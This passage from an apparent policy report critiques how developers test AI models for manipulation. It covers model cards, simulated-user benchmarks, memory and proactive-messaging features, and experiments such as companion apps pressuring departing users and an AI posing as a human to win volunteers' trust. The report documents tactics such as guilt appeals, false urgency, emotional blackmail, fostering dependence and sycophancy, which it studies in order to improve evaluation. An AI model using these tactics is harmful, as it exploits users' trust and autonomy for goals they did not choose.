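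Google DeepMind has continued to test newer models for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fourteen pages to harmful manipulation, including an assessment against the critical capability level and testing by independent outsiders. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has subsections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation. If a developer relied on a product restriction, such as leaving out memory, to limit manipulation, evidence that the restriction works would belong in a chapter like this.

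### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Some tests measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, which is easier than measuring whether it succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues measured both. In their public policy studies, they used a language model to search every response for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering.

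Explicit steering was not much more successful at changing people's minds, which suggests that manipulative cues were not what changed them. In public policy, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly on any outcome. In finance, explicit steering was better at strengthening opinions that people already held, but no better at reversing them. In health, it was better at reversing opinions. Participants were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings.

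These associations are fairly weak evidence about what each cue does. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign cues at random, so the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. They also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so some chance findings are likely. But the lack of a consistent link fits Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but showed no sign of being better at changing minds.

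Tests of willingness can also give very different results for the same model. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without tricks to get round its refusals. But outside testers hired by Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation and extremism, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. The two groups used different prompts and judged the answers differently, which could account for much of the gap.

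Neither finding can settle an inability claim, because a model's willingness to argue for extremism doesn't show how well it can do so. Refusals are better evidence for a trustworthiness argument. That argument also depends on the product, because the developer has to show that the model still refuses with the instructions and tools the product gives it.

### A word game between two models

xAI relies on a very different kind of test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The test, MakeMeSay, is a game that OpenAI designed. One model, the attacker, receives a secret codeword and tries to get another model, the defender, to say it. The attacker may not use the word itself. It loses if the defender guesses the codeword or has not said it after fifteen turns.

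Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its MakeMeSay games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller xAI model, that does not reason before it answers. The earlier Grok 4 had won 13 per cent. xAI describes MakeMeSay as a particularly simple test of manipulation and infers from the poor score that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

The reasoning resembles Clymer and colleagues' margin of safety, with the game as the easier version of the task. xAI also tested the model without its safeguards, as an inability argument requires. But the inference works only if the game is easier than manipulating people, which is doubtful. To win, the attacker has to lead a conversation towards one arbitrary word without giving it away, because the opponent wins by guessing it. Someone who wants to talk a lonely person into a bad investment can name the investment openly. A model that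 does badly at the game could therefore still be good at gaining people's trust.

The fall in MakeMeSay score from 13 per cent for Grok 4 to 8 per cent for Grok 4.20 is another reason for caution. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Grok 4 on most of the other capability tests that xAI reports, including a set of hacking challenges, where it succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for Grok 4. MakeMeSay may depend on something other than general ability, or the lower score may be chance. xAI does not give the number of games. If each model had played 100, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would overlap considerably, at about 4 to 15 per cent for Grok 4.20 and 8 to 21 per cent for Grok 4.

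Customers can use Grok 4.20 as a single agent or in a multi-agent mode, but xAI ran the manipulation test only on the single agent. The score therefore does not cover one of the two modes xAI set out to release. Several agents working together might plan a conversation better, or they might make no difference.

The same document also describes an automated audit in which Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18 per cent of tasks that involved acting as an agent. The figure rose to 32 per cent when the testers replaced its system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives to a model, with one that encouraged misuse. xAI attributes the increase to the model having become better at following system prompts. The audit measured willingness to cooperate, not success at manipulation, but it shows that the same model can behave quite differently under different instructions.

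The 8 per cent result shows only that Grok 4.20, acting as a single agent, rarely wins this game against this opponent. To draw a conclusion about people, xAI would need evidence that scores in the game predict success with people. It would need further evidence to extend that conclusion to people who talk to the model for months.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI, which designed the game, removed persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework. The framework is its main policy on severe risks, under which it tests new models for dangerous capabilities. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a published set of rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations.

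The revised framework tracks a capability only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new and either immediate or irreversible. Slow influence on individuals fits these criteria poorly. If an assistant steers someone into bad investments over six months, the harm is gradual, may be partly reversible, and is far smaller than the mass deaths or vast economic losses the framework covers. Similar harm to millions of users, however, could add up to a very large total.

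OpenAI's decision is not a claim that its models cannot manipulate people. A company most needs safeguards like usage rules and investigations when its model can do what the rules forbid. These safeguards also depend on what OpenAI can see. An investigator may be able to spot a network of accounts that spreads propaganda, but may find it much harder to notice an assistant that nudges one user a little every week, particularly if each message looks harmless.

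### Simulated users

A manipulation test can avoid harming anyone by using a language model in place of the person. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen models this way across 1,000 scenarios, which covered emotional support, shopping, life planning, public affairs and decisions with unclear rules. In each scenario, OpenAI's GPT-4o played a user with a set personality and particular weaknesses, for example someone close to retirement who knows little about finance. The simulated user wrote first, and the conversation lasted four turns.

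GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of fifteen manipulative strategies, including flattery, false urgency and encouraging dependence, and rated how well the simulated user had kept its independence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest total scores, averaging more than 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although its general capability was similar. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that training can separate ability from manipulative behaviour.

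Yue and colleagues found a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) between manipulation scores and independence, but it provides little evidence about real people. They calculated it from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual conversations. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so the correlation may also partly reflect how GPT-4o represents a manipulated person's behavior. Human annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations, which provides a check on the judge but cannot show whether a real person would have given in.

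Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack the unpredictable emotions, irrationality and resistance of real people. When Akbulut and colleagues added artificial conversations to their real ones, the model used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with people, probably because the two converse differently. Simulated users can therefore distort the tested model's behaviour as well as the outcome.

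Yue and colleagues found that the models tended to start by blurring or redefining the issue, while emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence came mostly in the later turns. A developer that looked only at the opening exchanges would underestimate how often the models used these two tactics. The conversations ended after four turns, so the results don't show whether the tactics would have levelled off or become more common with longer contact.

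Yue and colleagues also changed the instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue a goal such as keeping the user talking or making them more dependent, its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail rose by 0.70 and 0.36 points, and the simulated users became less independent. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy lowered the same scores by 1.41 and 1.03 points. With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions changed the simulated users' independence much. The effect of configuration may thus vary between models, so a developer cannot assume that a finding about a competitor's model holds for its own.

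Simulation could make longer tests much cheaper, since a developer could run thousands of conversations in a day. But before using the results to estimate how often real people would give in, the developer would have to show, with data from people, that simulated users respond to repeated contact the same way.

### Test conditions compared

None of the four tests below let the model use notes from an earlier session or contact its target again later. In the table, "first contact" means who started or arranged the conversation.

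| Test | Memory | Account | First contact | Tools | Duration | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro test (Google DeepMind) | Current conversation only | No lasting account | Researchers | Chat only | One conversation of several turns | People in the UK |
| Nine studies (Akbulut and colleagues) | Current conversation only | No lasting account | Researchers | Text chat only | One conversation of at least five exchanges | People in the UK, the US and India |
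| MakeMeSay (xAI) | Current game only | Not applicable | Testers | Game needs only messages | Up to 15 turns | Another model, Grok 3 Mini |
| CogManip (Yue and colleagues) | Current conversation only | Not applicable | Simulated user | Text chat only | Four turns | Simulated user, GPT-4o |

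## Memory and persistent accounts

Each test in the table covered a single conversation, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now carry information from one conversation to the next without any change to the model's weights.

### How a product remembers

A user tells the company's assistant in March that they are afraid of losing their job. For the assistant to bring this up in May, the product has to save a note about it under the user's account, retrieve the note at the right moment, and add it to the model's input along with the new message.

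Products differ in what prompts them to write a note. When ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and could easily have missed a passing remark about job cuts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT now uses a background process that combines information from many past chats, including details the user never asked it to keep. The process also revises old notes, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Claude saves individual topics while the user is chatting, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

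Retrieval can be very simple. In a Google DeepMind experiment described in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) generated a running summary of each participant's conversations at the end of each day and put it into the chatbot's system prompt for the next day. Commercial products can be more selective. Claude can search old chats for passages relevant to a request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve a response. A permanent summary would keep the note about the user's job in the model's input even when the user asked for a recipe, whereas search would tend to retrieve it only when the conversation turned to work or money.

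The way a product condenses conversations into notes can change the model's behaviour. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and five models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. It found that models were more sycophantic with a memory system than when they read the earlier chats, and that extracting notes substantially increased the sycophancy. A tester who imitates memory by pasting in old transcripts may therefore underestimate the real memory system's effect.

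### What an account adds

Claude keeps the same memory for a user's account on the web, desktop and phones. Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating tasks, also has access to that memory when it runs in the cloud. Something the user mentions on a phone at night can therefore affect a work task the next morning.

An account can also supply information that the user never gave the assistant. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, searches and YouTube history. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes asking Gemini for the family car's tyre size while queuing at a tyre shop. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres because of road trips it had found in the family's photos, and read the licence plate from another picture. But Woodward warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and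 wrongly infer that they love golf, when they only go because their son plays.

The model had no prior information about the volunteers in the company's test. When a user connects an email account, however, the model may have access to years of their history, even in the first conversation. A test of a user's first session with the assistant would therefore need to include a realistic email account, even if the test lasted only twenty minutes.

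### Defaults and controls

The main assistants have different memory defaults, which the table below compares using OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and the help pages of Anthropic and Google. The information on Gemini's use of past chats comes from Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, which reports that this setting stays on even if the user declines Personal Intelligence.

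| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Varies by plan, region and workspace; improved memory is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for personal plans; varies for organisations | Past chats on; access to Gmail, Photos and other apps off |
| Sensitive topics | May enter memory if the user shares them | Not saved unless the user opts in | Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about them |
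| What the user can inspect | A summary, and sources under some replies | An editable list of topics | Saved information, and a label under some replies |
| A single chat without memory | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Incognito chat, or memory turned off before the first message | Temporary chat, or personalisation turned off for that chat |
| Removing a fact completely | Delete the memory, the original chat and any other source | Delete the topic and the chat separately | Delete the chats and disconnect the app that holds the fact |

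Defaults can change quickly. When Anthropic announced the memory that chat and Cowork share (*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*), it left memory off for people on business plans until they turned it on themselves. According to its current help page, memory is on by default for each member of most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026.

Turning memory off doesn't always stop information from passing between sessions. If a Claude user turns memory off for one chat, Claude saves nothing from it to memory, but the chat stays in the user's history, where Claude can find it by searching from another chat. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories but can use existing ones unless the user opts out at the start. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the user's history. A developer that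 claims a product is safe "with memory off" therefore needs to say which settings it means.

### Four effects on influence

Memory and persistent accounts could make a model more influential by helping it tailor what it writes to a person. For example, a model with a saved note about a user's job could present a risky investment as protection against being laid off. A questionnaire or a connected inbox can also supply such facts, even before the first conversation.

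The model could also learn what works on that person. Suppose the user ignores a chart of past returns but becomes interested after a story about someone who retired early. With a record of both attempts, the model can start with a story next time instead of having to discover this again in every session.

Memory can help a model stay consistent across conversations. Without it, the model might recommend an investment on Monday and argue against it on Thursday, so that the effects partly cancel out. A model can nudge every user the same way without memory, but pushing each user in a different direction requires the product to store which direction applies to whom.

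Finally, repeated exposure to the same message may change people's minds. Users only have to come back, which is as easy with the chat window as with the assistant. Memory could still increase exposure if people return more often to a product with memory.

Learning across sessions is the only process that clearly depends on stored information about earlier conversations. If users' beliefs have changed after a month, a developer cannot attribute the change to memory without comparing those users with people who used the same model just as often with memory turned off.

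### An illustrative model of accumulation

The length of a test matters because shifts in belief can accumulate across sessions. Suppose each session shifts a person's belief by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift remains at the start of the next session. If Bₙ is the total shift just after session n, then B₁ = 3 and Bₙ = rBₙ₋₁ + 3, which gives Bₙ = 3(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

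| Just after session | Total shift if r = 0.5 | Total shift if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 19.5 |

Suppose the company considers a shift of more than 10 points unacceptable. With r = 0.9, the assistant crosses that limit in the fourth session, but with r = 0.5 it never does, because the total levels off at 6 points. A test that ends after one session measures a shift of 3 points in both cases.

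The total approaches 3/(1 − r), so it eventually passes 10 points if r is above 0.7. The company can rule that out only if it knows r, which requires contacting people again.

Memory might change several of these quantities. Tailoring could increase the 3-point shift per session. Reminding a user of what they concluded last week could increase r, and a product that people enjoy more could increase the number of sessions. Learning what works would make the shift grow from one session to the next. If each session moved the person 10 per cent further than the one before, the total would pass the limit in the eighth session and reach about 13 points after ten, even with r = 0.5. If tailoring instead made every session's shift 10 per cent larger by the same fixed amount, the total would reach only 6.6 points.

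All these numbers are assumptions. The model also treats every session as equally persuasive, although people may get bored, become suspicious or reach a point where their beliefs can't shift much further. It describes an average shift in belief, so it can't show how many people the assistant would harm.

### How long persuasion lasts

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had people discuss a political issue with an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, then contacted 2,782 participants five to ten months later. In the conversations they followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In a separate experiment on charitable donations, they detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

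Other experiments used shorter gaps. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a side test, within a much larger experiment, in which a chatbot presented social media favourably. About 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgments that were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

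Some research suggests that certain changes last longer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) identifies a weakness in their measure. Participants rated an AI-written statement of their belief, which often included the evidence they had given for it, so a lower rating might mean only that they had abandoned that evidence. The effects of factual rebuttals may also last longer than those of political arguments because rebuttals give people something specific to remember.

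These figures give a rough idea of r. If the social media effect faded at a steady rate, about 84 per cent of it survived each week. A steady fall to 14 per cent over ten months would mean a weekly survival rate of about 96 per cent. The difference may mean that effects fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, which a constant r cannot represent. Both values of r are above 0.7, so the combined effect of weekly sessions that each added 3 points would eventually exceed the company's limit.

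But with daily sessions, the slower of the two estimates of build-up, based on the social media test, gives a final total of about 125 points on a 100-point scale. That is impossible, so each session must add less as the shifts accumulate. Measuring how much less would require repeated sessions with the same people.

### Evidence on tailoring

In 2025, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg tested personalised political persuasion with about 77,000 participants. They gave models information about people's demographics or initial opinions through prompts, fine-tuning and a specially trained reward model. According to a summary by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, personalisation had a small effect compared with changes to the model's size, later training or rhetorical strategy.

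Other studies found larger effects. In 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT tailor messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits. These messages influenced people significantly more than untailored ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that when GPT-4 had personal information about people, it persuaded them more successfully than human opponents did.

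Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) report in *Personalized to Persuade* that Lin and colleagues analysed three political persuasion experiments after the fact and found that personalisation was the most effective strategy. But when Lin and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with a control group that received untailored answers, they found no significant difference.

Yazan and colleagues also found that tailoring can backfire. They gave 407 people a fictional decision about flood defences and had an assistant argue against the experts' advice. In some conversations, the assistant explained its points with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive unless it was also warm and complimentary, and even then it was no more persuasive than a neutral assistant that didn't tailor its points. The assistant announced that it was using the person's background,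 which may have seemed contrived. A model that drew on a person's relevant worry without mentioning its notes might be more persuasive, but the experiment did not test that.

These studies tailored messages in different ways, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain some of the conflict in the evidence. Most of this research used facts collected beforehand and measured the effect of one message or conversation, which matters more for a product with memory. The results are relevant only to the part of the accumulation model's 3 points that comes from tailoring.

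### Experiments with memory on and off

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues compared chatbots with and without memory. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no memory, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's received a profile based on a questionnaire. The chatbots differed in their system prompts, so the study is a fairly close test of changing the configuration without changing the model. The two personalised versions also received guidance on how to tailor their responses, so stored information was not the only difference between them and the version without memory.

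How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use and less with memory. But people with personalised chatbots sought advice and shared information differently. If memory leads people to disclose more, a model could have more information about them to use later, although five days is a short time to see that happen.

The study was designed to detect a difference between groups of 0.30 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people normally vary, and it could easily have missed a smaller one. The chatbot also had no hidden goal. During a pilot, the researchers noticed that it sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation and changed its instructions to stop this. The change protected participants, but it also removed a behaviour that a manipulative system might use.

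In 2025, Kirk and colleagues varied access to earlier chats as a secondary part of a four-week trial. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues report that access had no effect on how appealing people found the AI or on their social and emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. People may be more open to influence from a friend, but the trial did not test whether participants took advice they would otherwise have rejected.

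Memory has a clearer effect on what models write. *PersistBench* (2026) gave five models the same 200 queries with and without stored memories. Without the memories, all five were substantially less sycophantic but still failed about 30 per cent of the time. The language model that judged the answers had access to the memories in both conditions, so it may have marked down some answers for agreeing with beliefs the tested model had not been given.

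Sycophancy usually strengthens what a person already believes, so it is a different risk from steering them towards a new goal. It could still do harm over time, for instance if an assistant kept agreeing with a user's mistaken belief that an investment was safe. One remedy is to remove memory, and another is for the model to use it more selectively. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise when to ignore a stored memory, limit its use or update it.

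### Experiments lasting several weeks

The most direct evidence on slow political persuasion comes from the main experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

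The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over time.

This is good evidence that repeated contact doesn't necessarily produce a large effect. But many participants received very little persuasion. The chatbot could mention the policy only in passing, when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once in a relevant session. Four in ten participants never encountered such a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. On average, the chatbot raised the policy in about three conversations with each person when arguing for it, and in fewer than two when arguing against it.

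The small number of persuasive conversations does not fully explain the results. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet the effect on them was no larger. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was about three times the overall average among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, but less than twice the average among those who had one within a week. The researchers caution that these groups depended on what people chose to discuss, so the difference may have other causes.

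Velez and colleagues tested repeated exposure to a chatbot that took a consistent line, using an instruction that accounted for each person's original view. They did not compare chatbots with and without memory, or have the chatbot refine its approach as it learned how each person responded. They also chose politics, which people rarely discuss with chatbots. On their platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 per cent of conversations, while the 2026 midterm elections made up about 0.7 per cent. An assistant that steered people towards poor investments would have more opportunities to do so, and some users would already be asking for financial advice.

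Other long trials measured different outcomes. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT researchers ran in 2025, in which people talked with a ChatGPT model and reported how lonely they felt and how much they socialised. The trial shows that researchers can follow chatbot users for a month, but they could not tell from an effect on loneliness whether the model could lead someone to a chosen belief.

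Mitchell and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled trials can establish causes, but they rarely last more than a few weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use are more realistic, but companies hold most of them, and researchers cannot easily tell from them whether the chatbot caused a change. Simulated users behave less realistically as the simulation gets longer.

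### Do small personalisation effects make memory unimportant?

Giving a model someone's age, job or political views often does little to make it more persuasive in a single conversation. A developer could reasonably cite this evidence to argue that memory adds little to persuasion, if its assistant stored only details like these.

But the argument covers only one way memory might work. A model can't learn from a list of demographic facts which arguments a person has already rejected, and in a single conversation it can't return to something they half accepted last week. In the accumulation model, a fixed 10 per cent gain from tailoring hardly matters, while a 10 per cent gain that compounds with every session more than doubles the final shift. Nobody has shown that models can produce this compounding with real people. Velez and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that it happens by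 default, though there was little opportunity for it to occur in their experiment.

A better test would use the same weights throughout and give every participant the same number of sessions. Some would talk to a model without memory, some to one that stored facts about them, and some to one that also recorded how they had responded to earlier arguments. The model would pursue the same assigned goal in all three groups. Researchers would measure beliefs before and after every session to see how much each session changed them and how much of that change faded before the next. A comparison group that had neutral conversations would let researchers separate these effects from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

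Parts of this design already exist. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations, with more than 30,000 turns and measures of persuasion for each session. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes studies with many interactions over long periods, because a few conversations are unlikely to change strongly held views. To limit harm, researchers could use fictitious, low-stakes choices, as in the single-session tests.

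### Using memory to notice influence

Stored memory can also help people detect manipulation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to spot than persuasion within one. A monitor that can compare sessions from the same account may notice a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them.

Users can also look for signs of manipulation. Someone who opens Claude's list of topics and finds several entries about their fear of redundancy might wonder why the assistant keeps raising the subject. Gemini lets users regenerate a reply without personalisation and compare the two versions. If a suggested investment appears only in the personalised reply, personalisation may have prompted it, although a single comparison can't rule out ordinary variation between replies.

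Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can detect it by checking whether responses to the same prompts change. If the product has memory, an auditor who opens a new account might miss persuasion that targets long-standing users. To detect it, auditors would need to create test accounts with realistic histories and run the same prompts with memory on and off.

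The records that companies show users can be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI warns that its memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini sometimes displays the label for saved information by mistake. An entry such as "worried about losing their job" is also not evidence of manipulation by itself. To learn how the assistant used it, an auditor would need to know when the product retrieved it and what the model wrote next.

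Automatic updates can make a product's memory harder to audit. If the product rewrites its notes as circumstances change, the version that influenced a conversation in May may no longer exist in August. Keeping old versions would solve that problem but would require storing more personal information for longer. Auditors may also have trouble getting access. Anthropic doesn't let the owners of an organisation's account read individual members' memories, which protects employees from their employers but means that an auditor would have to ask each member for permission.

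## Outbound messaging and agent access

Outbound messaging and agent access give a model opportunities to use its notes about a user even when the user hasn't started a conversation.

### Who decides when to send a message

Products that write to people first differ in how much the user decides beforehand. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* includes the example of a recurring reminder of a parent's birthday. The user chooses the subject and the time, so the model controls little except the wording. The model decides more in monitoring tasks, where ChatGPT checks for changes and notifies the user when it finds a relevant one. A user might ask to hear when a parcel arrives, which requires little judgement, but if they ask for important news about their pension, the model has to decide what is important.

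Other updates come from the product without a specific request. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the feature did research each night based on the user's ChatGPT memory, past chats and feedback, and presented the results the next morning. OpenAI later retired Pulse and moved daily briefings into scheduled tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that proactive features had proved most useful when users could steer them. But users don't request every scheduled task. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update.

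The assistant may also choose the subject of a message and when to send it. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting some US subscribers exchange text messages with their "dot", a personal assistant within ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that the dot will also text users proactively with updates that may be relevant to them. The May message in the running example, which mentions the user's fear on the morning of a worrying email, would be one of these proactive texts.

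Such assistants are spreading quickly. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Meta's assistant, Muse, was still top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, although many people were still unsure what to do with these tools. *Claude Duet is Anthropic’s proactive AI agent answer to Muse* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed its rival in October 2026 but did not make it widely available at first. A month later, *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration for delivery updates* (Sood, 2026) described a test version of Google's messaging app in which Gemini can text US users price alerts, delivery updates and daily briefings once they enable the feature.

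All of these count as notifications, but they give the model very different amounts of control. A developer that tested birthday reminders would have little evidence about an assistant that chooses when to bring up money.

### What changes when the product can write first

Outbound messaging can increase the number of conversations. Suppose a user opens the chat window twice a week, or 26 times in 13 weeks. If the assistant also messages the user once a day and the user answers one in five, that adds about 18 conversations, for a total of 44. If each conversation has an independent 1 per cent chance of successful manipulation, the chance of at least one success rises from 23 to 36 per cent.

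The assistant can also choose a good moment to send a message. El-Sayed and colleagues list timing among the factors that affect how susceptible people are to persuasion. ChatGPT can already run a task when an email arrives from a particular sender or with a particular subject, if the user has set up the trigger. Timing could matter even if persuasion fades quickly. An effect that lasts two days may be enough if the model can message the user the evening before they sign a contract, but it is of little use if the model must wait for the user to write.

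An assistant that can send messages first can resume an attempt to manipulate someone after they have left the conversation. If a user refuses a suggestion and closes the app, the assistant can raise it again the next day, when the user is tired or has forgotten why they refused.

A product can limit all of this. When Meta tested follow-up messages from user-made chatbots in 2025, a chatbot could send a follow-up only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it could send only one, The Decoder reports. Meta confirmed the tests and said that follow-ups came only after a user had started a conversation, according to TechCentral.ie. This limit prevents a chatbot from asking again every day. OpenAI's limits are much looser. ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks, which respond to activity such as a new email, can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day for each user.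 Most runs would presumably have nothing to do with persuasion, but the limit would not stop a model from repeatedly trying to persuade someone.

### Companion apps and the end of a conversation

The best-controlled evidence on keeping people in contact comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app.

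In five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from about 14 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies. The researchers used a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so this behaviour did not depend on a long history with the user. But the apps differed in their models, instructions and how they made money, so the comparison cannot show why Flourish was different.

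De Freitas and colleagues tested whether emotional pressure keeps people talking by having 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person was randomly assigned a neutral reply or one of five kinds of pressure. After the neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. All five kinds of pressure kept them longer. The most effective, which aroused their curiosity, kept them for 98 seconds and 3.6 messages.

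This experiment isolates the effect of the parting message, because the model and the rest of the product stayed the same. People stayed only a short time longer, and enjoyment was not why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone wrote back after being pressured, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people replied out of politeness.

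A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. The message that aroused curiosity worked about equally well after both. Some pressure of this kind can therefore work without memory or a long acquaintance, and a developer can test for it in a single session. But the conversations differed by only ten minutes, so the result may not apply to appeals to guilt after months of daily contact.

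Companies may have little commercial reason to remove the most effective messages. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the parting messages and imagined they were using the app. They recognised the curiosity message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but unlike needy or controlling messages, it did not make them significantly more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others.

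None of these experiments tested outbound messaging. The chatbot replied to the user's goodbye, and nobody contacted the participants the next day. A company whose product has no outbound messaging would still need to check how its chatbot responds when people try to leave.

### A week of text messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-day experiment in which an AI system wrote to people first. The experiment tested whether AI could take over the work of romance scammers, who spend weeks gaining a person's trust before asking for money. Volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. They believed that both were human, but one was the AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

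Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46 per cent complied with the AI's request and 18 per cent with the human's. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would probably have done better.

The percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. Because everyone had both partners, a standard paired test would give a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both, so the difference could be chance. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful.

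Even a much larger study of this kind could not show what outbound messaging contributed. The AI system combined two language models, a false identity, daily summaries of earlier conversations and a component that restarted the conversation after a long silence. Replacing the human with the AI changed all of these at once. The volunteers had also agreed to write every day, so the researchers could not measure whether messages from the AI brought back people who would otherwise have stopped writing.

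The study is better evidence about the whole system. It shows that models available in early 2025, with memory and the ability to message people first, could keep up a relationship with them for a week and gain their trust. A single-conversation test of either model would not have measured this.

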